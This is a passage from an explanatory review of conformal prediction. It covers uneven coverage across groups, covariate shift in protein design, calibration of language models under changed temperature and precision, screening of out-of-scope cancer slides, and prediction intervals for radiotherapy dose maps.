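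Split conformal prediction reached 90 percent coverage when all communities were weighted equally, but did not stay at that level across the four racial weightings. Gibbs and colleagues' method reached 90 percent under all five weightings. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) tested the split method on the same data after changing the racial make-up of the test communities, one group at a time. Coverage was too low in two of the four cases and too high in the other two. In a similar experiment, *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) reports that the split method's coverage was far too low when the shift was in the share of Black residents.

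In *Posterior Conformal Prediction*, Zhang and Candès (2024) predicted the crime rate with a random forest and 99 features, then searched for the slice of communities with the lowest coverage. A slice contains all communities for which some weighted sum of features, such as unemployment plus poverty, lies within a given range. Overall coverage was about 90 percent, but coverage in the worst slice was about 80 percent. Such a search overstates the gap because some slices have low coverage by chance. However, three more flexible methods had about 90 percent coverage in their own worst slices, so most of the gap is not due to chance.

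The split method gives every community an interval of the same width, although crime rates are harder to predict in some communities than in others. In Zhang and Candès's experiment, prediction errors were larger in communities with lower median incomes, while population size made almost no difference. A single width is therefore too narrow for many poor communities and wider than necessary for many rich ones.

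### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

A natural response is to demand 90 percent coverage at every possible input. A theorem rules this out if the method must meet three conditions:

- It has 90 percent coverage at every single input, not just on average.
- It does so whatever distribution the examples come from, as long as they are independent draws from it.
- It has only a finite number of examples.

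The expected size of its sets is then infinite at every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly, which means every input when the inputs are continuous. This holds even if the actual distribution is smooth and simple. If the outcome has a limited range, the sets must contain at least 90 percent of that range on average. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) traces the result to Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014).

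This holds because a sample cannot distinguish between two possible worlds that differ only at one exact combination of features, x. In the first world, the crime rate depends on the features in some ordinary way. In the second, the crime rate at x is equally likely to be anywhere in its range. A sample of 650 communities will almost certainly contain none with exactly the features x, so samples from the two worlds look the same. In the second world, 90 percent coverage at x requires a set that on average contains 90 percent of the range. Since the method gets the same kind of data in both worlds, its sets at x must be equally large in the first. The argument works for any x, and if the range has no limit, the expected size is infinite.

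Zhang and Candès illustrate the problem with elections. There is only one Santa Clara County, and without assumptions the votes in other counties give no information about how it will vote.

Tibshirani and colleagues derive the theorem from classical hypothesis testing. Leaving a value out of a prediction set means rejecting the hypothesis that it is the true value. Coverage then limits how often the test rejects a true value, and the size of the set depends on how often it rejects false ones. A result that Charles Kraft published in 1955 and credited to Lucien Le Cam shows that a test cannot distinguish two possibilities that produce the same data. A test that rejects the true value at most 10 percent of the time under both possibilities therefore rejects at most 10 percent of the values at x. This limit applies to every method, conformal or not, and a procedure that ignores the data and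 returns every value 90 percent of the time does just as well.

Useful sets are possible if we drop one of the conditions. The textbook interval for linear regression has exactly 90 percent coverage at every input, but only if the outcome is a linear function of the features plus normal noise of constant size. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, allowed any data distribution and looked for weaker forms of conditional coverage, such as 90 percent coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Ordinary conformal prediction at 99 percent achieves this, because even if all the misses fall in one tenth of the population, that tenth has a miss rate of only 10 percent. But everyone then gets a 99 percent set, and without further assumptions no method can do much better.

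The marginal guarantee does limit how uneven coverage can be. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) proves that for any share δ, at least 1−δ of inputs have coverage of at least 1−α/δ. With 90 percent sets, at least half of all inputs have 80 percent coverage or more, and at least four fifths have 50 percent or more. The bound allows zero coverage for the worst tenth, so it does not contradict the theorem. If the standard deviation of coverage across inputs were known to be 10 percentage points, the bound for four fifths of inputs would rise from 50 to 70 percent.

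For some problems, coverage at every input may not be the right goal. In the blog post *On conformal prediction*, Cherian asks what is random about a photograph's label once we know all its pixels. If the label is fixed, a method with a fixed threshold either always covers it or never does, so "90 percent coverage for this photograph" has no obvious meaning.

### A separate threshold for each group

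The oldest partial remedy is to calibrate each group separately, as with the image classes, so that each group has its own 90 percent guarantee. Vovk and colleagues introduced this method in 2003 as *Mondrian conformal prediction*, named after the painter's grids of rectangles.

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) compares the two approaches on survey data with twelve groups defined by race and education. The table gives coverage for five of the groups, averaged over 100 random splits.

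| Group | Average size | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, college degree | 151 | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Hispanic, college degree | 209 | 88.7% | 91.7% |
| Hispanic, some college | 266 | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| White, high school or less | 1,184 | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| Asian or other, some college | 144 | 92.3% | 93.5% |

Separate thresholds for each group raised the lowest coverage among the twelve groups from 86.7 to 89.7 percent. They did little to make coverage equal, since the average distance from 90 percent fell only from 1.4 to 1.2 percentage points. Some small groups ended up with coverage above the 90 percent target.

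The method leaves fewer examples for each threshold and requires groups that do not overlap, but a town can have both a large Black and a large Hispanic population. Splitting the crime data at the median of each of the four racial percentages would create 16 separate groups. With 650 calibration communities, each group would have about 41 on average, and its long-run coverage would typically differ from the target by nearly 5 percentage points.

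Separate thresholds can also lower coverage for people who are unusual within their own group. For example, if a model makes larger errors for tall people, a threshold calibrated on women alone will be lower than one calibrated on everyone, because fewer women are tall. It will therefore cover tall women less often. Zhang and Candès found this pattern when they predicted the use of medical services for 6,000 people in a national survey. A second model classified some women as more likely to be men, based on their characteristics. These women had lower coverage with a separate threshold for women than with one threshold for everyone, although coverage for women as a whole met the guarantee.

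### Conformalized quantile regression

Instead of dividing the population, a user can train the model to predict how uncertain each outcome is. *Quantile regression* estimates a chosen percentile of the outcome rather than its average. For a 90 percent interval, the model estimates the 5th and 95th percentiles for each input, which form a band that is wide where outcomes vary a lot and narrow where they do not. These estimates may be wrong, so Romano, Patterson and Candès proposed calibrating them in 2019. In their method, *conformalized quantile regression*, the score of a candidate y is

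max(lower estimate − y, y − upper estimate).

The score is how far y lies outside the band, and it is negative if y lies inside. Suppose the band for a town's crime rate is 0.10 to 0.30. A rate of 0.34 scores 0.04, and a rate of 0.25 scores −0.05. If the calibration threshold is 0.02, every band grows by 0.02 at each end, so this town's interval is 0.08 to 0.32. A town with a band of 0.40 to 0.90 gets 0.38 to 0.92. If the original bands were too wide, the threshold is negative and the intervals shrink.

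The guarantee is still only marginal. Coverage approaches 90 percent at each input if the percentile estimates converge to the true percentiles as the data grow, but nobody knows how close they are for a given dataset. Cherian points out that calibration corrects every band by the same amount, so it cannot fix a band that is too narrow for poor towns and too wide for rich ones.

Gibbs and colleagues ran conformalized quantile regression on the crime data, calibrating the two ends of the band separately. Coverage weighted by single features still deviated from the target, though only slightly when the percentile estimates were linear. The intervals were shorter than the constant-width ones from linear regression. In Colombo's experiments on the same data, with a 95 percent target, conformalized quantile regression gave slightly longer intervals than the constant-width method, averaging 0.68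 against 0.65, but this difference was about as large as the variation between random splits.

A score chosen only to make sets small tends to make coverage less even. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that, among all methods valid for exchangeable data, the score that gives the smallest sets on average is one divided by the probability density of the outcome given the input. Like the simple score for photographs, it uses one cut-off everywhere, so a town whose crime rate is very uncertain may get a small or even empty set.

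### Coverage under chosen weightings

Gibbs and colleagues start from the fact that conditional coverage, meaning 90 percent coverage at every input, is equivalent to 90 percent coverage under every weighting of the inputs. No method can guarantee this for all weightings, but a method can guarantee it for a chosen family of them. A family that contains only equal weights gives the marginal guarantee. If the family contains weights of 1 inside a group and 0 outside, it gives coverage for that group. Weights can also vary smoothly, like the racial percentages in the crime data.

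The method makes the threshold depend on the input.

1. Choose the features that define the weightings, such as a constant and the four racial percentages.
2. For a candidate crime rate y in the new community, compute the score and add it to the 650 calibration scores.
3. Fit a threshold to all 651 scores by quantile regression. The threshold is a weighted sum of the chosen features.
4. Keep y if its score is no higher than the threshold for the new community.

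The fit in step 3 penalises each score above the threshold by 0.9 times its distance from the threshold, and each score below by 0.1 times its distance. If the threshold is a single constant, raising it slightly reduces the total penalty by 0.9 per unit for each score above and increases it by 0.1 per unit for each score below. The total is therefore smallest when nine times as many scores lie below the threshold as above it. This is the usual 90 percent threshold, and the method is then the same as split conformal prediction.

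The threshold can also depend on the percentage of Black residents. Once the fit is optimal, raising the threshold slightly in proportion to that percentage again cannot improve it. This condition now weights each community by its percentage of Black residents, so communities with scores below the threshold make up 90 percent of the total weight. Because the fit treats all 651 communities alike, the new one has the same expected weighted coverage as the rest. Scores exactly at the threshold raise coverage slightly above 90 percent, and a randomised version of the method removes this excess.

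The new community's score has to be part of the fit. Jung and colleagues had earlier fitted the threshold to the calibration scores alone. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, this method's coverage fell clearly short when the number of features reached 5 to 10 percent of the number of calibration examples. Including the new score requires a separate fit for each candidate y tested, but a quick search finds the cut-off because the decision changes from "keep" to "drop" only once as the candidate's score rises.

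For independent draws from any distribution, the method has at least 90 percent coverage under every non-negative weighting in the family. If the family consists of groups, which may overlap, and the scores have a continuous distribution, coverage for each group is at most

1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n+1) × the group's share of the population).

With 650 calibration communities and four groups that each contain half of them, coverage for each group is between 90 and 91.2 percent. With 20 groups that each contain a tenth, the upper limit on coverage is above 100 percent, so the formula no longer rules out prediction sets that contain every possible value.

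### The user has to choose the weightings

The guarantee covers only the weightings the user names in advance. For the crime data, Gibbs and colleagues assumed a user who cares about race but not particularly about age, unemployment or income. They handled these other features with a flexible family of smooth weightings and a penalty that keeps the threshold from following every detail of the data. The penalty removes the exact guarantee, but the fitted threshold can be used to estimate the size of the coverage errors. They estimated that coverage was too low for communities with many older residents and too high for those with high incomes. These estimates agreed closely with the observed coverage at the two points they checked.

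A user who sees such a warning can add age to the named features, but naming every feature can make the results worse. Gibbs and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which no feature was related to the outcome. As they named more features, the sets grew and the worst coverage error increased. The choice of features also affects which groups have guaranteed coverage. Weighting by the percentage of Black residents does not guarantee 90 percent coverage for the tenth of communities where that percentage is highest. In the crime experiment, coverage for such communities did improve on the split method, but guaranteeing 90 percent would have required defining them as an explicit group.

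Sometimes the user doesn't know which group a new example belongs to. Gibbs and colleagues worked with microscope images of cells from 51 laboratory experiments, where the task was to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells had received. Small differences between experiments affected the images, and the split method's coverage varied widely from one experiment to another. Because the experiment would be unknown for a new image, they trained a model to estimate which experiment each image resembled and used these estimates as the features. Coverage was then close to 90 percent for all the experiments and cell types they tested.

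Race may also be missing from the test data even when the calibration data include it. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) repeats the crime experiment under this condition. Gibbs and colleagues' method reached the target for all four groups when race was available, but it and the other older methods failed to when race was hidden. The new method makes the threshold depend on the remaining features and chooses it to minimise the squared coverage gaps across racial weightings in the calibration data. Coverage became more balanced, but the guarantee is approximate, and the possible error grows when the remaining features predict race poorly or the calibration set is small.

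Zhang and Candès let the data determine the groups. Their method defines types of communities by the size of the model's prediction errors and gives each community a probability of belonging to each type. To compute the threshold for a new community, it gives more weight to calibration communities with similar probabilities. On the crime data it found three types, one of them mostly low-income communities with large errors. Coverage in the worst slice rose from about 80 to nearly 90 percent, with intervals about as long as the split method's. The other improved methods needed longer intervals. The method guarantees coverage for communities with similar type probabilities. It adds a little random noise to these probabilities, because otherwise they could identify a single community and the impossibility theorem would apply again. The guarantee does not extend to groups the user chooses, such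 as racial groups, without further steps.

### Measuring the gaps that remain

No method can close every gap, so users need a way to measure those that remain. One measure is the average distance between coverage and the target. In the example at the start of this section, nine tenths of the population are 5 points above the target and one tenth is 45 points below, so the average distance is 9 points. Squaring the distances before averaging, then taking the square root, gives large gaps more weight and results in 15 points. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) uses averages of this kind, with the k-th power in place of the square, as the quantity to keep small.

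The difficulty is estimating them. Each test example shows only whether its set contained the answer, and no other example has exactly the same features. Braun and colleagues turn this into a classification problem:

1. Label each test example 1 if the set contained the true answer and 0 if it did not.
2. Train a classifier to predict this label from the input's features.
3. On examples the classifier has not seen, compare its predictions with a constant forecast of 90 percent.

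If coverage is 90 percent at every input, no classifier can beat the constant forecast on average. If one does, its advantage estimates how uneven coverage is. Measured by squared error, a classifier that recognised the two groups in the opening example would beat the constant by 0.0225, the square of 15 percentage points. A weak classifier misses some of the unevenness, so apart from sampling error the test can only understate it. A result near zero may mean that coverage is even or that the classifier was poor. In an artificial example, the measure gave an average distance of 7.6 points for ordinary conformal prediction and close to zero for a method with more even coverage.

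Colombo proposes the variance of coverage across inputs, which also tightens his lower bound. He estimates coverage at each input from its nearest neighbours, and on the crime data all four methods he tested had variances between 0.007 and 0.010. With this dataset the estimate uses only about five neighbours, and the average of five yes-or-no outcomes, each with a 95 percent chance of success, has a variance of 0.0095 by chance alone. A method with perfectly even coverage would have scored about the same, so these figures are little help in judging the methods.

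## Designed proteins and compressed language models: when calibration data no longer match

Coverage can vary across groups and still be right on average if calibration and test data come from the same source, but the average can be wrong if they come from different sources. The on-line methods for drifting data adjust as the true answers arrive, but users often need a trustworthy prediction set before any arrive. A biologist, for example, wants to know how far to trust a model's prediction before paying for the laboratory test.

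### Weighting the calibration scores

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, solve the problem for one kind of mismatch, *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. For example, a hospital might calibrate a model on mostly young patients and then use it on mostly old ones, while patients with the same features still have the same chance of each outcome.

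Their method, *weighted conformal prediction*, weights each calibration example by the probability of its input in use divided by the probability of that input in calibration. If patients over 70 make up 10 percent of the calibration data and 40 percent of the patients in use, each patient over 70 gets a weight of 40/10, or 4, and each younger patient gets a weight of 60/90, or about 0.67. The method then computes the threshold in four steps.

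1. Compute the weights of the n calibration examples and of the new input.
2. Divide each weight by the total of all n+1, so that the resulting shares add up to 1.
3. Sort the calibration scores and add up their shares, starting from the smallest score, until the total reaches 1−α. The score at that point is the threshold.
4. If the total never reaches 1−α, because the new input's own share is larger than α, the threshold is infinite.

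With 100 calibration patients, ten of them over 70, the calibration weights add up to 100. A new patient over 70 has a weight of 4, which brings the total to 104, so the ten older calibration patients account for 40/104 of it, or 38 percent. If the model makes larger errors for older patients, their extra weight raises the threshold. When all the weights are equal, each patient's share is 1/(n+1) and the method is ordinary split conformal prediction.

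In the ordinary proof, if we know the n+1 examples but not their order, each is equally likely to be the new one. After a covariate shift, the probability that an example is the new one is its share of the total weight. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so coverage is still at least 1−α, provided that every input that can occur in use could also have occurred in calibration.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with five features each. They created a shift by resampling the test data with known weights. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90 percent intervals covered 82.2 percent of the shifted data on average. Using the correct weights raised average coverage to 90.8 percent, but coverage varied more from split to split.

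The extra variation arises because uneven weights make the calibration set less informative. A common rule of thumb for the *effective sample size* is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For 1,000 examples of equal weight, the effective sample size is 1,000. If 10 of them instead have weight 100 and the other 990 have weight 1, the weights add up to 1,990 and their squares to 100,990, so the effective sample size is 1,990²/100,990, or about 39. The ten heavy examples carry about half the total weight, so the threshold depends largely on their scores. By the formula for long-run coverage given earlier, the standard deviation of coverage is then about 5 percentage points instead of 1. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran the ordinary method on unshifted data with the calibration set cut down to the effective sample size, coverage varied by almost the same amount as with weights.

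In this example, any new input with a weight above about 221 gets an infinite prediction set because it carries more than 10 percent of the total weight. The calibration data then contain too little information about such inputs to support a 90 percent guarantee.

### Proteins proposed by the model itself

Suppose a biologist measures the brightness of a few hundred fluorescent proteins, trains a model on them and uses it to propose a brighter one. The new protein is unlike most of the measured ones, so the inputs have shifted, but the relation between a protein's sequence and its brightness has not changed. The shift depends on the data themselves, because different measurements would have produced a different model and different proposals. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) call this *feedback covariate shift* in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*.

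The weights above assume that the new input is independent of the training data. To remove this assumption, Fannjiang and colleagues consider every way the measured proteins and the new one could have exchanged roles. For a candidate brightness y and a measured protein i, they

1. take protein i out of the training data and put the new protein in, with brightness y;
2. retrain the model on these data;
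3. compute how probable it is that the design procedure, using this model, would propose protein i;
4. divide by the probability of protein i in the original sampling, which gives its weight.

The rest of the method is full conformal prediction with weighted scores, and coverage is again at least 1−α. This holds for any model and any design procedure that do not depend on the order of the data, as long as the procedure proposes only proteins that could have appeared in the original sample.

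The weights depend on y, so the method needs a new set of models for every candidate value. With 96 measured proteins and the 111 candidate values in the main experiment, this would require 10,767 models. For ridge regression, each model's prediction is a linear function of y, so 97 models are enough.

Weighting suits protein design unusually well because the biologist controls both probabilities in the ratio. She knows how she sampled the original proteins, and she chose the rule that proposes new ones.

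To measure coverage, Fannjiang and colleagues needed the true brightness of every protein the model might propose. They used a dataset built from two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. In an earlier laboratory study, researchers had made all 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations of these differences and measured how brightly each glows in red and in blue. Fannjiang and colleagues trained the model on 96, 192 or 384 random variants and then drew a new one with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). A larger λ favours high predictions more strongly. At λ = 0 the draw is random, and at λ = 6 a variant with a predicted brightness of 1.5 is about 400 times likelier to be drawn than one with 0.5.

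In 2,000 trials per setting on the blue data, coverage stayed close to the 90 percent target and never exceeded 92.4 percent. The intervals grew with λ and shrank with more training data. At λ = 6 with 96 or 192 training proteins, many intervals contained the whole range of brightness in the dataset, so they gave almost no information about the proteins the model proposed. Weights that ignore the feedback have no coverage guarantee here. They often gave larger sets than necessary, though the two methods agreed more closely when adding one data point changed the model little.

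The intervals can also help the biologist choose λ. Above λ = 2, the lower end of the interval for red brightness became less likely to exceed the brightness of one of the two original proteins, even though the average prediction kept rising. For blue brightness, that probability was still rising at λ = 6.

The second experiment had far more data, about 8.5 million measured sequences. The task was to design part of the shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapy, so that more of the shells assemble and carry their genetic payload. Fannjiang and colleagues trained a neural network on all but a million of the sequences and calibrated on 10,000 of the rest. Because the calibration sequences played no part in training, this split removes the feedback, and the simpler weights of Tibshirani and colleagues are valid. Coverage was very close to 90 percent for every λ from 1 to 7. Infinite prediction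 sets were rare up to λ = 4, but at λ = 7 more than 17 percent of the proposed sequences had one. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest a λ of 4 or 5 as a reasonable choice.

### When nobody knows the ratio

Outside design problems, the user usually has to estimate the ratio of probabilities. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from inputs in use, which doesn't require knowing the true answers. If the classifier gives an input probability p of coming from use, the input's weight is p/(1−p). This worked well on the wing data, where average coverage was 91.0 percent with either of two classifiers. But even with only five features, the more flexible classifier, a random forest, sometimes gave p = 1 and therefore an infinite weight, so they had to keep p between 0.01 and 0.99.

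The approach breaks down with many features. As their number grows, the classifier separates the two groups more easily, until nearly every weight is close to zero or enormous. A good classifier would separate the ImageNet photographs and sketches discussed earlier almost perfectly, and no weighting of the photographs can make up for the missing sketches.

The other reason applies even when the ratio is known exactly. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, and in use the average of each one moves by half a standard deviation. Each shift is modest, but their effects on the weights multiply. If we replace the sums in the formula by their expected values, 1,000 examples are worth about 780 with one such feature, 290 with five and 80 with ten.

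Sometimes the user knows that the shift comes from a few variables. In an example by Tibshirani and colleagues, a model predicts life expectancy from thousands of genetic measurements, and the population it is applied to has a different mix of ancestries from the calibration population. If the measurements depend on ancestry in the same way in both populations, the full ratio equals the ratio for ancestry alone, which is much easier to estimate.

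Newer methods also avoid estimating the full ratio. *KMM-CP* (2026) uses kernel mean matching, which sets the weights directly so that a large family of features has about the same averages over the weighted calibration inputs as over the inputs in use. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization*, the 2025 paper that shifted the racial make-up of the crime data, fits a threshold that depends on the input and uses a penalty instead of explicit weights. The 2026 paper on weight clipping caps the largest weights, which raises the effective sample size but introduces some bias. The exact guarantee holds only for exact weights, so methods that estimate or cap them give approximate coverage.

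### The same questions under different settings

Coverage can also fail when the model changes, even if the inputs and true answers stay the same. A company may store a language model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, which is called *quantization*, or change the temperature, which makes the model's probabilities sharper or flatter. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) measures how such changes affect conformal prediction.

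They tested eight small models, with up to about 7 billion parameters, on four benchmarks with a fixed list of possible answers. Each model ran under twelve settings, combining three levels of precision (16, 8 and 4 bits) with four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2). They used the simple score, one minus the probability of the answer, and aimed for 90 percent coverage.

The largest effect was on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. Doula and Mühlhäuser tested the models at 4 bits and temperature 0.5. When they calibrated under the same settings, coverage averaged 0.902 across the models. When they calibrated under the other eleven settings, it averaged 0.639, and with the worst of the eleven for each model, it averaged 0.508.

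Suppose a question has four options and the model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 at temperature 1. At temperature 2 these become 0.37, 0.26, 0.20 and 0.17, and at 0.5 they become 0.72, 0.18, 0.07 and 0.03. If the third option is correct, its score is 0.80 at temperature 2 but 0.93 at 0.5. A threshold of 0.83, calibrated at temperature 2, would include the correct option at temperature 2 but exclude it at 0.5.

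Precision mattered less than temperature. With the temperature still at 0.5, averaging over the three precision levels in use gave almost the same drop in coverage, to 0.648 on average and 0.520 at worst. The drop also varied widely between tasks. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, coverage fell from 0.912 to 0.827 on average, while on a benchmark of phone commands it hardly changed.

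Mismatched calibration can also make coverage either too high or too low. On a task of sorting encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories, one 7-billion-parameter model had coverage of 0.946 with mismatched calibration when used at temperature 0.5. Averaged over all four temperatures of use, its coverage under the worst calibration was 0.220, with 0.222 labels per set, so more than three quarters of its sets were empty. This is probably because the model is nearly always right at low temperatures and gives its answers very high probability, so calibrating there produces a very strict threshold. At higher temperatures, even its most probable answer fails to meet that threshold.

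A user who knows the settings in use can calibrate under them. For a user who does not, Doula and Mühlhäuser propose computing a threshold for each of the twelve settings and always using the largest. A larger threshold can only add answers to a set, so the set includes every answer that calibration under the actual settings would have included, and coverage is at least 90 percent under each of the twelve. The guarantee does not extend to other settings, such as a temperature of 0.3.

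The table gives the cost, averaged over the eight models with 4-bit precision in use.

| Benchmark | Matching calibration | Largest threshold, temperature 0.5 in use | Largest threshold, averaged over the four temperatures in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (about 9.5 options) | 7.1 options, 90% coverage | 7.5 options, 92% coverage | 8.9 options, 98% coverage |
| CommonsenseQA (5 options) | 2.0 options, 91% coverage | 2.1 options, 91% coverage | 3.8 options, 97% coverage |

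Using the largest threshold enlarges the sets only slightly at temperature 0.5, because that threshold usually comes from a low temperature anyway. At higher temperatures it lets in almost every option. On MMLU-Pro this loss was small, since even matching calibration data excluded only two or three options per question. The sets with poor coverage averaged 4.0 options, so a user who judged the method by set size alone would have preferred them.

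### How much coverage can be lost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give a lower limit on coverage for any data, exchangeable or not. The user gives each calibration example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed before seeing the data, and computes the threshold from the weighted scores, with a weight of 1 for the new example. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (sum over i of wᵢ × dᵢ) / (1 + sum over i of wᵢ).

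Here dᵢ is the *total variation distance* between the distribution of the whole list of scores and its distribution after example i and the new example swap places. This distance, which runs from 0 to 1, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the data are exchangeable, swapping them doesn't change the distribution, so every dᵢ is 0 and the usual guarantee holds.

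If the examples are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of example i and the new example. If this distance grows by 0.0001 with each step back in time, coverage with 1,000 equally weighted examples is at most 10 percentage points below its target. If the weights instead shrink by 1 percent with each step back, the shortfall is at most 2 points. On Australian electricity data from the 1990s, weights of this kind raised average coverage from 85.2 to 89.0 percent.

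The likelihood-ratio weights of Tibshirani and colleagues can correct a large covariate shift, but only if the user knows the ratio. The weights of Barber and colleagues do not require this ratio, and they preserve the guarantee if the data turn out to be exchangeable. However, they help only if the user can guess which examples resemble the new one.

The bound can be calculated only if the distances are known, which they usually aren't. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that estimating a total variation distance is impractical without the probability densities. It instead estimates the loss of coverage by applying optimal transport to unlabelled data, measuring how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Barber and colleagues think a rough idea of the likely change is often enough to choose sensible weights.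 But the bound does not show whether coverage will be too low or too high, and if the new example comes from an entirely different distribution, no method can guarantee anything without further assumptions.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. If one system rounds its scores to three decimals and another does not, the total variation distance between their scores is 1, because rounded scores are always multiples of 0.001 and unrounded scores almost never are. Yet the rounding hardly changes coverage. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces the total variation distance with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the probabilities of falling below each possible threshold. This distance is never larger and is often much smaller.

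If all the calibration examples come from one distribution, the loss of coverage is at most the distance between the distributions of calibration and test scores. In the language-model audit, the worst mismatch lowered coverage by 39 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, so changing the settings must have moved the scores by a distance of at least 0.39 on average. That is much too large for a method designed for small departures from exchangeability.

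### Screening out unfamiliar slides

Another response is to refuse inputs that the calibration data do not represent. TRUECAM, described by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, does this before it computes any prediction set. It decides from microscope slides which of two common subtypes of lung cancer a patient has, a distinction that matters because the treatments differ.

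TRUECAM first flags slides outside its scope, using a neural network modified to be less certain about images far from its training images. It then discards the parts of each remaining slide that are too ambiguous to help. Finally, conformal prediction turns the network's output for each patient into a prediction set. A set with one subtype is a diagnosis. When the set contains both subtypes, the system abstains and leaves the case to a pathologist.

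With a standard image network and a 95 percent target, TRUECAM abstained on about 15 patients in the test set, leaving them for referral, and reduced the number of wrong diagnoses from 14 to fewer than 4. Zhang and colleagues also mixed lung slides with an equal number of slides from other cancers. The original networks often labelled the other cancers as one of the two lung subtypes. TRUECAM screened out those slides, and its error rate was the same as with lung slides alone.

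The guarantee applies to the slides that pass only if the calibration slides go through the same screen. Otherwise the screen itself creates a mismatch. The test was also fairly easy, because slides of bladder or eye cancer differ more from the lung cancer slides than lung slides from a hospital with a slightly different stain would. A screen that checks only inputs would not have helped in the language-model audit, where the questions were the same and only the model's settings had changed.

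## Radiotherapy doses and medical images: outputs with thousands of numbers

In the cases so far, each answer was a single label or number, so a prediction set was a short list or an interval. A radiotherapy plan is a map of the radiation dose at every point in part of the patient's body. On a grid of 128 × 128 × 128 points, that is about 2.1 million numbers. The prediction set still contains every dose map that scores no higher than the threshold, but there are too many to list, and the set may be so large that it rules out almost nothing.

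Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026), in *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, worked on this problem for head-and-neck cancer. Planning a treatment is laborious and plans vary between experts, so researchers train neural networks on past plans to predict what dose is achievable for a new patient. The input is a CT scan with outlines of the tumour targets and the nearby organs. Brodeur and colleagues trained 16 copies of one network on 200 public cases and averaged their predictions. The average error on 100 other patients was 2.5 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose), compared with a highest prescribed dose of 70 Gy.

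### One score per patient

Fifty calibration patients supply one error for each point in each body, but the errors within one patient tend to be large or small together, so the exchangeable unit is the patient, not the point. Pooling all the errors into one calibration set can therefore make coverage fall short of its target. Suppose the target is 90 percent, there are only five calibration patients, and the network's error is the same at every point in any one body. Pooling would put the threshold at the largest of the five errors. A new patient's error has a 5/6 chance of being no larger, so coverage would be about 83 percent, even with a million points per patient.

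Calibrating each grid position separately would be valid, because each patient then contributes one error to each position's calibration set, but the same position can lie inside one patient's head and outside another patient's body.

Brodeur and colleagues therefore reduce each patient to a single score, and they compare two ways of doing this.

- The *maximum score* is the largest error at any point in the body. For at least 90 percent of patients, the intervals then contain the true dose at every point.
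- The *quantile score* is the error that 90 percent of the patient's points do not exceed. For at least 90 percent of patients, the intervals then contain the true dose at 90 percent of the points or more.

Either way, the interval at each point is the predicted dose plus or minus the threshold, cut off at 0 and 80 Gy. With 50 calibration patients, the threshold is the 46th smallest score, and average coverage is 46/51, or 90.2 percent. By the Beta distribution described earlier, about one calibration set in nine would give long-run coverage below 85 percent, and the millions of points do not reduce this risk.

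The table gives the median interval width in Gy, averaged over 25 random splits of the 100 patients into calibration and test halves.

| Score | Thresholds | Tumour targets | Organs at risk | Rest of the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | One | 45.5 | 56.1 | 43.9 |
| Maximum | One per region | 24.8 | 36.5 | 43.9 |
| Quantile | One | 17.9 | 17.9 | 17.7 |
| Quantile | One per region | 8.6 | 15.4 | 19.2 |
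| Quantile, scaled by the networks' disagreement | One | 8.6 | 15.5 | 12.2 |
| Quantile, scaled by the networks' disagreement | One per region | 8.1 | 14.6 | 12.6 |

In every row, the guarantee held for 89 to 91 percent of test patients. The interval widths differ greatly, and an interval of 56 Gy on a scale that ends at 80 Gy is of little use to a doctor.

Covering every point at once requires much wider intervals than covering a single point, even when the errors at different points are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. In that case, one point needs an interval of ±1.64 for 90 percent coverage. To cover 10,000 points together with 90 percent probability, each interval must cover its own point with probability 0.9 to the power 1/10,000, or 99.9989 percent. This requires intervals of ±4.4, and a million points require ±5.3.

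The extra width needed to cover all points at once grows slowly with the number of points, so it explains only part of the intervals' width. If the errors were normally distributed with an average size of 2.5 Gy, their standard deviation would be about 3.1 Gy, and covering a million of them would take about ±17 Gy. The actual threshold was at least 28 Gy, since the intervals in the organs at risk were 56 Gy wide. The maximum score depends on a single point, so one unusually large error in a patient can widen the intervals everywhere. They are then much wider than needed at nearly all other points. The intervals contained the true dose at practically 100 percent of points.

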